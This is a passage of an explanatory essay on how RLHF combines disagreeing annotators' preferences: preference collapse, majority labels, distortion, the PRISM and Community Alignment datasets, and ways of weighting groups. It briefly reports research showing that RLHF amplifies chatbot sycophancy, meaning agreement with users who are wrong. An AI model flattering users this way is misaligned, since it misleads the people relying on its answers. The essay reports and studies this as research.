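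So reward models don't always follow the majority. But this protects the two people who like red only if green is among the options. If annotators compare only red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who like blue claim to prefer green to red, red's total drops to 5 and blue wins with 6.

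### How a 30% minority disappears

With only two answers, a Borda count is a majority vote and leaves no room for compromise. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. The best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Putting 0.85 back into the formula returns the 70–30 split, so the scores still reflect the minority's view. That view is lost when engineers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

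How far it disappears depends on the tilt strength β, the strength of the push towards high scores relative to the drift penalty. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A and B in the ratio

(0.7 / 0.3)^β to 1.

With β = 1, the trained model reproduces the 70–30 split. With β = 5, the ratio is about 69 to 1, so the model gives the minority's answer only 1.4% of the time. The table shows this percentage for other splits and tilt strengths.

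| Annotators who prefer the minority's answer | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 45% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 12% | 1.7% | practically never |
| 30% | 30% | 1.4% | 0.02% | practically never |
| 20% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | practically never |

The right-hand columns are the realistic ones. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose penalties equivalent to tilt strengths between 10 and 100.

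*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and shows that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Training maximises the average score, which is highest when the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, even if that answer leads by only 51 to 49. Only the drift penalty prevents this, and it pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, not towards what annotators prefer. If 30% of annotators prefer an answer that the model gave 90% of the time before training, the trained model gives it 79% of the time with β = 1 and 12% with β = 5, neither of which matches the annotators' 30%. Some developers stop training early to limit the collapse, but Xiao and colleagues reply that the model is still being trained towards the wrong target.

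These formulas describe an ideal end point that real training only approaches, but actual models can also produce a narrow range of answers. Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and others that language models often put more than 99% probability on the dominant opinion in a survey question. Slocum and colleagues asked a trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. The stories concern style more than values, but they show the same narrowing where no answer is better than another.

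Both groups tried to fix this by changing the penalty so that it rewards variety. Xiao and colleagues measured the distance between a model's answers and the preferences in its reward model, where zero is a perfect match. Their method cut this distance from 2.23 to 1.57 in one small model and from 1.16 to 0.68 in another, so more than half of the mismatch remained. Slocum and colleagues' method has a setting that can in theory reproduce a population's preferences exactly. In their experiments, the writing was worse at that setting, and a compromise between variety and the standard method worked best.

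Matching the split isn't obviously the right goal either. If each user wants her own group's preferred answer, a model that always gives A satisfies 70% of users. A model that gives A 70% of the time satisfies each minority user 30% of the time instead of never, but it satisfies each majority user only 70% of the time instead of always, so the average falls to 58%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each user wants instead. It adds that the losses from a common model accumulate for a person whose tastes in formality, detail and style all differ from the majority's. Personalisation would help her, but it would not settle questions in which one user's answer affects other people.

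### Labels by majority vote

Many developers remove disagreement before they train the reward model. They show a pair of answers to several annotators, keep the majority's choice as the label and discard the rest, which most engineers would think of as cleaning the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that this step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the colour example, blue beats both other colours and red beats only green, so blue now comes first and the two people who like red get their last choice.

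Majority labels also hide the size of the majority, since a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label. In practice the panels are small, so some of the minority's preferences remain in the data by chance. If a developer shows each pair to three randomly chosen annotators, a group with 30% of the population will outvote the others on about 22% of panels. With nine annotators per pair, that falls to about 10%, so paying for more judgments per pair gives the minority less influence. Training then enlarges the difference. With β = 5, an answer's chance falls from 1.4% under individual labels to about 0.16% under three-person majority labels.

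In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked in Malaysia for acceptable answers that are lost when developers keep only the winning answer, which they call "preference-validity compression". Their opening example is the date of the country's independence. Two answers are defensible: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A label that allows only one winner discards the other date.

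In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on matters such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt, and each person could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the support of two or more judges. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, for example, all three judges accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. A single-winner rule would keep only the first answer, so it can discard even views with majority support.

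The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges accepted 65% of all the answers, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have passed the same test. Their written reasons suggest that they were not choosing at random, but the figure alone cannot show this. Chua and colleagues also say that their sample is too small to represent Malaysia. Stronger evidence is that the judges accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgments, a view that an annotator who must pick a winner cannot express.

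### Paraphrases that change the winner

All five people in the colour example rank green directly below red, so green could represent a slightly clumsier paraphrase of red. Blue beats red by three votes to two when they are the only options. Adding green makes red win the Borda count by 7 to 6, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Language models produce many such near-duplicates because they tend to express the same few ideas in different words. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard reward-model training is sensitive to these near-duplicates. An opinion can therefore win or lose partly because of how many versions of it the model happened to generate. A minority whose way of speaking is rare in the training text has no control over that number.

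Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that are similar to many others, so that ten paraphrases together count about as much as one distinctive answer. This solves the mathematical problem once someone has defined similarity, but people can disagree about that definition. Two prayers that look nearly identical to a developer may belong to churches that disagree about the very words that differ.

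### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can have any score, independently of the others. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so a change that raises one answer's score also moves many others. As an extreme case, suppose a reward model measures only length. Annotators nearly always prefer shorter replies, but they all prefer one condolence message to a slightly shorter, rather curt one. The model has only one weight for length, and training makes it negative to fit the many other comparisons, so the curt message gets the higher score despite the unanimous vote against it.

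According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that reward models with many features can fail in the same way. The theorem covers models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features and learn only the weights. It holds for a broad family of training objectives, including Bradley–Terry. Developers often train the features too, but Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer reward models.

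The theorem shows only that such failures are possible, and complete unanimity is rare. The weakness is still striking because every standard voting rule respects a unanimous preference. The practical risk is greatest for preferences that seldom matter elsewhere in the data. For example, a small community might agree completely on how to address its elders, but training could override that preference to fit thousands of comparisons about something else.

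### How much benefit comparisons can lose

None of these rules accounts for how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, trained on feedback from customers who mostly come from well-off families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This makes the service slightly better for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

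Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can be. They suppose that each person's benefit u from an answer lies between 0 and 1. Distortion is the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve, divided by the average benefit under the trained policy, in the worst case. People are more likely to choose the answer that benefits them more:

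P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(η(u(A) − u(B))),

where η sets how reliably their choices follow their benefits. With η = 10, a person who gains 0.1 more from A picks it 73% of the time, and one who gains 1 more almost always picks it.

The same reasoning applies to the admissions chatbot. For 32% of students, information about the grant is worth 1 and any other topic is worth nothing. For the remaining 68%, other topics are worth 0.1 and the grant is worth nothing. The first group almost always picks the grant and the second picks it 27% of the time, so the comparisons split about evenly. But the average value of information about the grant is 0.32, while that of any other topic is about 0.07, less than a quarter as much. If there are many other topics like this, a developer with one comparison from each student can't tell which topic a third of the students badly need.

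Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no aggregation rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, which is 5 in this example. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that can choose a mix of answers, reach this limit. RLHF does worse even without a drift penalty, with a distortion of at least about η when η is large, although it cannot exceed 25 for η = 10. The same results apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' choices.

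With a drift penalty, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with η. The example behind this result is unusual because annotators mostly compare answers with one that the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how bad the loss can be when the compared answers come from the model that engineers are about to train, as they often do. All of these figures are worst cases, not estimates of how much benefit any existing chatbot loses.

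More information from each annotator would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people in the population and how common each kind is. A developer could then aim for a balance between them that seemed fair. This works only if the data record which judgments came from the same person, but standard reward-model training pools judgments anonymously.

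### When disagreement is noise

A defender of standard RLHF can argue that much of the disagreement has nothing to do with values. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless replies from the AI company Anthropic, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Annotators get tired, misread answers and choose at random when two replies are equally good.

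Amplification is an advantage where that is true. Suppose the question is factual and each annotator has a 70% chance of recognising the correct answer. The comparisons then split 70–30, as before, but a model that gives the majority's answer 98.6% of the time is much better than one that reproduces the annotators' error rate. Majority labels help for the same reason. This defence applies to arithmetic, computer code and facts such as the boiling point of ethanol, and to disagreements caused by slips of attention.

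It also needs the errors to be independent. If most annotators make the same mistake, training makes it worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses chatbots' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. It shows mathematically how a bias in annotators' preferences can enter the reward model and then grow when engineers train the language model on the reward model's scores.

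Comparisons can mislead even when annotators make no errors and agree with one another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that has to choose among several ways of tackling questions. Because comparisons record only which answer won, they can rank a way too low if it works well on every question but is not the best on any. They prove that the loss can be large even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid the problem by checking answers automatically and rewarding the correct ones. The noise defence is therefore weaker the more a task depends on annotators, and weakest on questions such as how to console the bereaved.

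A single dataset contains both kinds of disagreement, and a 70–30 split looks the same whether it comes from careless annotators or from two groups with different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on data that combined judgments made under two sets of instructions, one to prefer helpful answers and the other to prefer harmless ones. The range showed where the two goals conflicted, although the model had no data on which instructions a rater had followed. A wide range still does not show whether raters were confused or held opposing convictions. Asking the same people again would help, because convictions mostly stay the same from one day to the next, unlike careless mistakes, but the developer would have to know who gave each judgment.

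## PRISM: who is asked, and how much each group counts

To tell careless answers from real differences in values, developers need to know who gave each judgment, but early feedback datasets rarely recorded this. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people to talk to chatbots and rate the answers, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They released the data, and later researchers have built on it to study whose feedback shapes a model.

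Earlier projects usually drew on a much narrower group of people. In an early Anthropic project, 28 people, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback, and OpenAI used 40 annotators in a similar project. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38.

### Recruitment and ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, in November and December 2023. This gave them more control over who took part than the Moral Machine allowed, because its players found the site on their own. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they used samples that match simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran a separate study in each country, with at most 100 places, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not crowd out the rest.

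Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and about how a chatbot should behave. Nearly everyone thought it important that a model be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on whether it should reflect their own values, with scores spread widely on both sides of an average of 54.

Each participant then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to her, and two on something that people in her community disagree about. Up to four of 21 language models answered her opening message. She rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, hidden from her. She then continued the conversation with the model she liked best. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

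Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly to capture how strongly people prefer an answer, though they acknowledge that its scores are harder than rankings to compare between people.

### Topics and favourite models

In the first of the three case studies, Kirk and colleagues tested whether people from different backgrounds talk to chatbots about different things, and found that to some extent they do. Participants from the United States raised abortion more often than those from any other region, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. Of the links between identity and topic that the researchers tested, 11% were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%.

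Most topics still attracted a mixture of people. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked, in almost the same words, whether God exists. People who asked the same question preferred different answers, so their disagreements did not come only from their choice of topic.

In the second study, the models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places when only American participants counted. A small Llama model from Meta dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and a small model from Mistral rose seven among participants from Africa. These shifts are weak evidence of regional taste, because PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even 100 participants drawn at random from the whole dataset gave a noisy ranking, with support spread fairly evenly over the top ten models.

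The models' rankings also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did very well on controversial subjects and poorly in open-ended chats, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the reverse. A developer can therefore change which model wins by giving the same raters different things to talk about.

### Choosing a model for everyone else

The third study simulates what happens when a few people choose a model that everyone must use. It works as follows.

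1. Draw a group of people from the American or British sample. Some draws take 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample. Others take 100 people who are all men, all white or all aged 45 and over.
2. Find the model with the highest average rating in that group.
3. Impose this model on a wider population, and measure how well it suits them. One measure is their average rating of the model. The other is how often they picked it as the best of the answers they saw.
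4. Repeat with many random draws, and compare the results for the whole population with those for women and non-binary people, for people who are not white and for people under 45.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American data, 100 men made worse choices for the population than 100 people drawn from all of it. Groups drawn from one part of the population generally left people outside that part worse off.

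White participants were an exception. The models chosen by a group of 100 white Americans suited the American sample as a whole better than those chosen by a representative group of 100, but they suited non-white participants worse. This is probably because most of the sample is white, so an all-white group shows more clearly what the majority likes. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would conclude that leaving out non-white raters had improved the product.

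No choice of sample could have satisfied everyone. The model that Americans picked most often was the favourite only 45% of the time when its answer was one of four, compared with 25% by chance. The simulation is also narrower than real training, because its groups choose among finished models instead of shaping a new one. Developers had already tuned all 21 models, so some people may have preferred kinds of answers that none of the models gave, a problem that the later Community Alignment project examined.

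### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further by training models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, again through Prolific. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were crude or hostile. About three people rated each answer, and they gave different scores in roughly 85% of cases.

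Men were less likely than women to rate an answer as toxic. Ali and colleagues describe the difference as 18%, but this figure refers to odds. If half of women would give an answer a high toxicity rating, about 45% of comparable men would. Black participants were more likely than white participants, and conservatives more likely than liberals, to rate an answer as emotionally aware. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings, so in this experiment country mattered less than gender, politics or ethnicity.

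The researchers then took equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They trained a separate model on each group's ratings and repeated this with seven language models. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of higher- and lower-rated answers without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

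Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a 0-to-1 scale, than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by about 5 percentage points, and so did training on white instead of Black participants' ratings. Ali and colleagues call these differences improvements, which assumes that GPT-4o-mini's standard is correct. Black participants had applied a different standard from white participants to the same answers, and nobody asked them to rate the finished models. The experiment shows that a group's ratings affect the model's behavior, but not that the resulting model is better for that group's members.

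Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters. They trained models on toxicity ratings using each method and measured how much it reduced toxicity.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating at random | −0.146 |
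| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about one and a half times as much as majority voting did. Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since three ratings per answer give more training material than one. Ali and colleagues report no test that holds the amount constant. But averaging, which like majority voting leaves one rating per answer, did almost as well as keeping them all. Suppose three people rate an answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5 out of 5. Majority voting gives 2, discarding the third person's objection, while averaging gives 3. A single strong objection may point to toxicity that the other raters missed. This is a good reason to keep dissenting ratings when everyone wants less of the same thing, but it does not settle what to do when two groups want opposite things.

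### Five ways to weight people

PRISM's participants had no power over how any company would use their ratings, and Kirk and colleagues admit that this kind of participation is thin. A developer who uses such ratings has to decide how much each person's ratings should count. During training, the developer applies that decision by multiplying each rating's effect on the model by a weight.

Suppose a chatbot must address strangers either formally or informally in three countries, which have 100 million, 25 million and 4 million people. In the largest country, 45% of people favor formal address, compared with 60% in the middle one and 70% in the smallest. The chatbot has 20 million users in each of the two larger countries and 2 million in the smallest.

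| Weighting rule | Largest country | Middle country | Smallest country | Support for formal address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 78% | 19% | 3% | 48.7% |
| By number of users | 48% | 48% | 5% | 53.3% |
| By square root of population | 59% | 29% | 12% | 52.4% |
| By country | 33% | 33% | 33% | 58.3% |

Formal address loses if every person counts equally and wins under the other three rules, even though people's preferences are the same in each case. Training then enlarges whichever lead the weights produce.

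Weighting by population, or one person one vote, is based on the idea that people matter equally wherever they live. Its drawback is that the largest country's preferences almost always prevail, even on matters where smaller countries have their own settled customs.

Giving each country one vote, as the United Nations General Assembly does, protects those customs. The argument for this rule is that countries are communities with their own languages and institutions, which a model trained mostly on the preferences of larger neighbours could weaken. But each person in the smallest country counts 25 times as much as one in the largest. The rule also does nothing for minorities within countries or for stateless peoples such as the Kurds.

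The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946, for assemblies in which each country sends a delegate who votes as the majority at home has decided. A citizen affects her delegate's vote only if her compatriots are evenly split. If N people vote independently, as though tossing coins, the chance of that is about

0.8 / √N.

The chance that a citizen decides her delegate's vote is about 1 in 12,500 in the largest country, 1 in 6,300 in the middle one and 1 in 2,500 in the smallest. A citizen of the smallest country is five times as likely to decide her delegate's vote as a citizen of the largest. Weighting each delegate's vote by the square root of the country's population in millions (10, 5 and 2) gives every citizen about the same influence over the total.

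Penrose's square-root argument transfers poorly to AI training. People in the same country do not vote independently, because they read the same news and share a history. When opinion shifts together across a whole country, the chance of an even split falls roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N, and the same reasoning then favours weighting by population. Annotators also have no delegates voting for them. Their judgments enter the training data one by one, so a square-root weight makes each person in the smallest country count five times as much as one in the largest. A developer might still choose this weighting as a compromise between treating people equally and treating countries equally, but Penrose's proof would not support the choice.

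Weighting groups by their share of users favours the people the chatbot's answers affect every day, and companies already have the usage figures. It can also make an early advantage permanent, because people who find that a chatbot handles their language or customs badly use it less. Their preferences then count for less, and the next version serves them even worse.

The fifth option is to weight people by how much the system affects them, whether or not they use it. A job applicant may never see the model that screens her application, and Baum's passengers choose a driving style that pollutes the air other people breathe. This option seems the fairest of the five in principle, and the simulation by Kirk and colleagues illustrates why by separating those who choose a model from those who must accept it. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to judge who is affected and how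 badly, and the answer is different for a question about recipes than for one about hiring.

### Ten people in a thousand

Weights can only adjust the judgments that a developer has collected, and a small group may supply too few to show much about what it wants. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population supplies about ten, and by chance the number could easily be five or fifteen. If half of the ten prefer some answer, the true share in the group could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. For the whole population, the same sample gives a margin of only about 3 percentage points either way.

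Asking those ten people for more ratings doesn't help much, because even a thousand from each would show only what they like, not whether they resemble the rest of their group. Keeping only the majority's label for each pair of answers loses even these ten people's preferences. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair, members of a 1% group will form the majority on about 3 panels in 10,000.

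The standard remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would give. Suppose the developer recruits 200 members of the group and 800 other people. The margin of error for the group shrinks from about 31 percentage points to 7. The sample as a whole is now lopsided, so the developer reweights it, giving each person the weight

share of the population ÷ share of the sample.

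Each member of the group gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.20, or 0.05, and everyone else gets 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24. The group again counts for 1% of any overall result.

This costs some precision. With unequal weights, a sample of n people is only as informative as a smaller sample with equal weights, whose size is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

Here the 1,000 people give about the same precision for the whole population as a simple random sample of 816, so the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.4 percentage points. That small increase is worth accepting in exchange for much more precise estimates for the group.

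The sample loses far more precision if the developer increases the weights without oversampling. Raising the original ten people to 20% of the total gives each of them a weight of 20, against about 0.8 for everyone else. The estimates are then only about as precise as those from 215 equally weighted people, and one careless annotator among the ten affects the result as much as 25 people outside the group.

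Oversampling also does not settle how much a small group's preferences should count. It helps a developer learn what the group wants, but a group that counts for 1% after reweighting will still lose nearly every dispute. A developer who wants to give the group more than its share, or protect it with a different aggregation rule, has to justify that choice with an argument about fairness.

Finding participants is harder than paying for them, at least on PRISM's scale. Kirk and colleagues budgeted about £10 per participant, so 190 more people would have cost less than £2,000. But every eligible Prolific worker in Africa lived in South Africa. Nobody in PRISM lived in India or China, and only 13 participants were born in either country. Reweighting cannot fill such gaps, because there are no ratings to weight. It can correct for the overrepresentation of the United States and the United Kingdom,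 where 48% of participants lived but only about 5% of the world's population does. But each participant elsewhere would then count about 18 times as much as an American or British one, and the 61 in Israel would represent most of the Middle East.

### Who decides what counts as a group

Oversampling and weighting both require someone to write a list of groups. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed set of categories suits the whole world. They received 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. Groups of one or two people are too small to compare, so they sorted the answers into a few broad categories.

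The researchers first used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to sort the answers into categories, but it made mistakes such as classifying people who answered "American" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the results. They agreed on about 95% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Some decisions had no correct answer. For example, they put people who identify with a religion culturally but don't believe in God in that religion's category, although such people may side with atheists on a question about prayer. Some analyses combined Indigenous peoples and Arabs under "Other", although the two groups have little in common apart from being few in the sample.

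Even well-chosen categories may not match the disagreements that matter. Ali and colleagues measured how far members of the same group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants, so people in every group disagreed with each other a good deal. Giving a group more weight favors the most common view within it, which can leave the group's dissenters worse off than before. Kirk and colleagues suggest grouping people by the preferences they reveal instead. This fits the definition of a minority as people with shared preferences, but such a group has no name, no spokesperson and no way to object to how researchers drew its boundary.

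People also belong to several groups at once. Two genders, six age bands, five ethnicities and five religions make 300 combinations. A dataset the size of PRISM has an average of five people for each, and many combinations have no one. Developers can weight a sample to have the right shares of women and Muslims, but these totals would look correct even if every Muslim in the sample were a man. Multiplying the weights for each trait can also magnify one person's unusual views. If a developer triples the weight of one underrepresented group and quadruples that of another, someone who belongs to both counts twelve times.

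### English as an entry requirement

PRISM accepted only people who were fluent in English, and 99% of its text is in English. The fluency requirement excludes few people in Britain, but in Mexico or Chile it limits the sample to people who have learned English well through school, work or travel. Kirk and colleagues concede that the sample overall leans towards white, Western and educated people, and about 59% of participants have a university degree.

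Weighting by country or population would make this worse in one respect. It would give more influence to the 67 participants living in Mexico, who all speak fluent English and use a crowdworking website, and would treat their ratings as representative of a country where most people do neither. If English-speaking Mexicans share more tastes with Americans than other Mexicans do, the data will understate the difference between the countries. A larger sample from the same source would have the same bias but a smaller margin of error.

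Translation removes only part of the language barrier. Ali and colleagues gave German participants the whole survey in German, but the prompts and answers were translated from English. Participants were therefore judging how an English-language model talks about gender, rather than questions and answers as a German speaker would have phrased them. Forms of address, proverbs and religious phrases often have no exact equivalent, so some disagreements appear only when people read and write in their own language.

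## Community Alignment: the answers people choose and the answers models give

PRISM's participants could rate only the answers that models gave them. Recruiting a wider range of raters does little to help someone whose preferred answer never appears. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Meta, investigated how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the answers people chose with those that 21 models gave. They then collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, using a different method to generate the answers.

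### Two dimensions of values

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel analysed the World Values Survey and found two dimensions that explain much of the variation in people's answers. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People with traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, while people with secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People with survival values put economic and physical security first and tend to have low trust and low tolerance of outsiders. People with self-expression values emphasise the environment, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and gay people, and having a say in decisions.

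The survey measures these values with questions about God, abortion and national pride. To test whether the same values affect what people like in a chatbot, Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a wedding toast. In 42 of them, the answers varied along one of the two dimensions. Each prompt came with four short answers: one from each end of the dimension, a balanced one, and the one a Llama model gave when it wasn't asked for any particular values.

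A traditional or survival answer scores 0, a balanced answer scores 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression answer scores 1. A participant's position on a dimension is the average score of the answers she chose. Someone who picks three traditional answers, two balanced ones and one secular-rational one scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 6, or about 0.33, which is moderately traditional. The main analysis excludes every prompt on which the participant chose the default answer.

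### What people chose

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Participants read 20 of the prompts in their own language, although half of those in India read them in English.

The scores were distributed similarly in all five countries. They centred on "balanced" but spread widely, with many people in each of the four corners of the map. This is surprising because the same two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the prompts were about everyday matters. A devout Brazilian and a secular French person may disagree about abortion and still want the same travel tips. If so, weighting countries differently, as in the formal-address example, would change little here,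 because most of the disagreement is between people in the same country.

Some of the spread must be due to chance, however. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. Americans chose the default answer 61% of the time, so the average American made only five or six scored choices, or about three per dimension. A person who picked at random among the three remaining answers would often land far from the centre after three choices. The exploratory study before the survey is better evidence that the values matter. About 200 people in each country could write their own preferred answers to some prompts, and the two dimensions stood out in what they wrote and chose.

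### What the models gave

The 21 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Each answered the same prompts 20 times in its own words. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more or less secular, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer people had seen. Its judgments were right for 80% to 91% of the answers that the researchers had already labelled, depending on the language and the dimension.

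In English, nearly every model's answers fell in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese showed the same tendency, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models' answers were closer to traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to write an introduction to an essay about Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but about free access and saving time in Hindi.

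Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is hard to interpret because, if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, people who chose at random three times on each dimension would produce a match of about 40%. It also does not mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. In the United States, 61% of people chose the default Llama answer, as did 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, when chance alone would give 25%. They may have liked its clarity or tone rather than its values.

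The finding about the models is firmer than the finding about the match because it doesn't depend on a few choices per person. Models from different companies kept giving answers from the same corner of the map when asked the same everyday questions.

### When no answer expresses a view

This uniformity affects training before annotators compare any replies. Zhang and colleagues give an example similar to the bereaved daughter's. If the model writes four secular replies, annotators who wanted a religious one have to choose among them by length or warmth. The reward model then learns which secular reply they preferred, and the data contain no record that anyone wanted a religious one.

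Developers usually draw the candidate answers independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. If a model gives a religious reply with probability p, the chance that four independent draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁴.

With p = 4%, that is about 15%. This happens to be the average share of sets of four in which Zhang and colleagues' models gave at least one answer expressing traditional values. For survival values, the average was 30%. Turning up the randomness did not reliably help, since it varies the wording more than the values.

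Suppose 30% of annotators would pick a traditional answer whenever they saw one. Because traditional answers appear in 15% of the sets, those picks would make up only 4.5% of the data. In the other 85% of sets, these annotators' judgments count as support for answers they did not want. Giving these annotators more weight would only amplify those judgments, and no aggregation rule can rank an answer that nobody has written. Even if a 70% majority preferred traditional answers, picks of those answers would make up only about a tenth of the data.

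### Asking for answers that differ

The remedy in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer among the candidates makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by prompting the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four together rather than separately.

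The effect is visible in GPT-4o's replies to a user who is procrastinating and wants to chat. Four independent replies all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one reply welcomed the break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested five minutes of work first, and one said that life is not all about productivity.

Across the everyday prompts, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction mentions neither value, so the models could evidently express both but seldom did so without the instruction. Roughly half of the sets still lacked one or the other. Because the model writes the alternatives, a traditional annotator can only choose a traditional answer written by a model, which may not be what people in her community would say.

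To test whether the change helps training, the researchers had GPT-4o act as an annotator with a fixed taste, such as always picking the more traditional answer. It chose between answers to the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, using three sets of candidates: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 older models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. The researchers then trained models on these choices and measured how often the trained model's answers suited the annotator's taste better than the original model's. A score of 50% means training made no difference on this measure. The table gives the results for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation.

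| Annotator's taste | One model, independent answers | 21 models, PRISM's answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The model learned a little about traditional and survival values from PRISM's answers, but far more from negatively correlated ones. It also learned more about the values that models already favour, because people's choices among four similar secular answers reveal little about who wants a more secular one. Negatively correlated sampling gave scores between 55% and 96% across both model sizes and all three methods that retrain the model.

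Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement for every method and value, but the small model scored lower with negatively correlated answers (43%) than with PRISM's (49%) when they showed it ten examples of survival-minded choices instead of retraining it.

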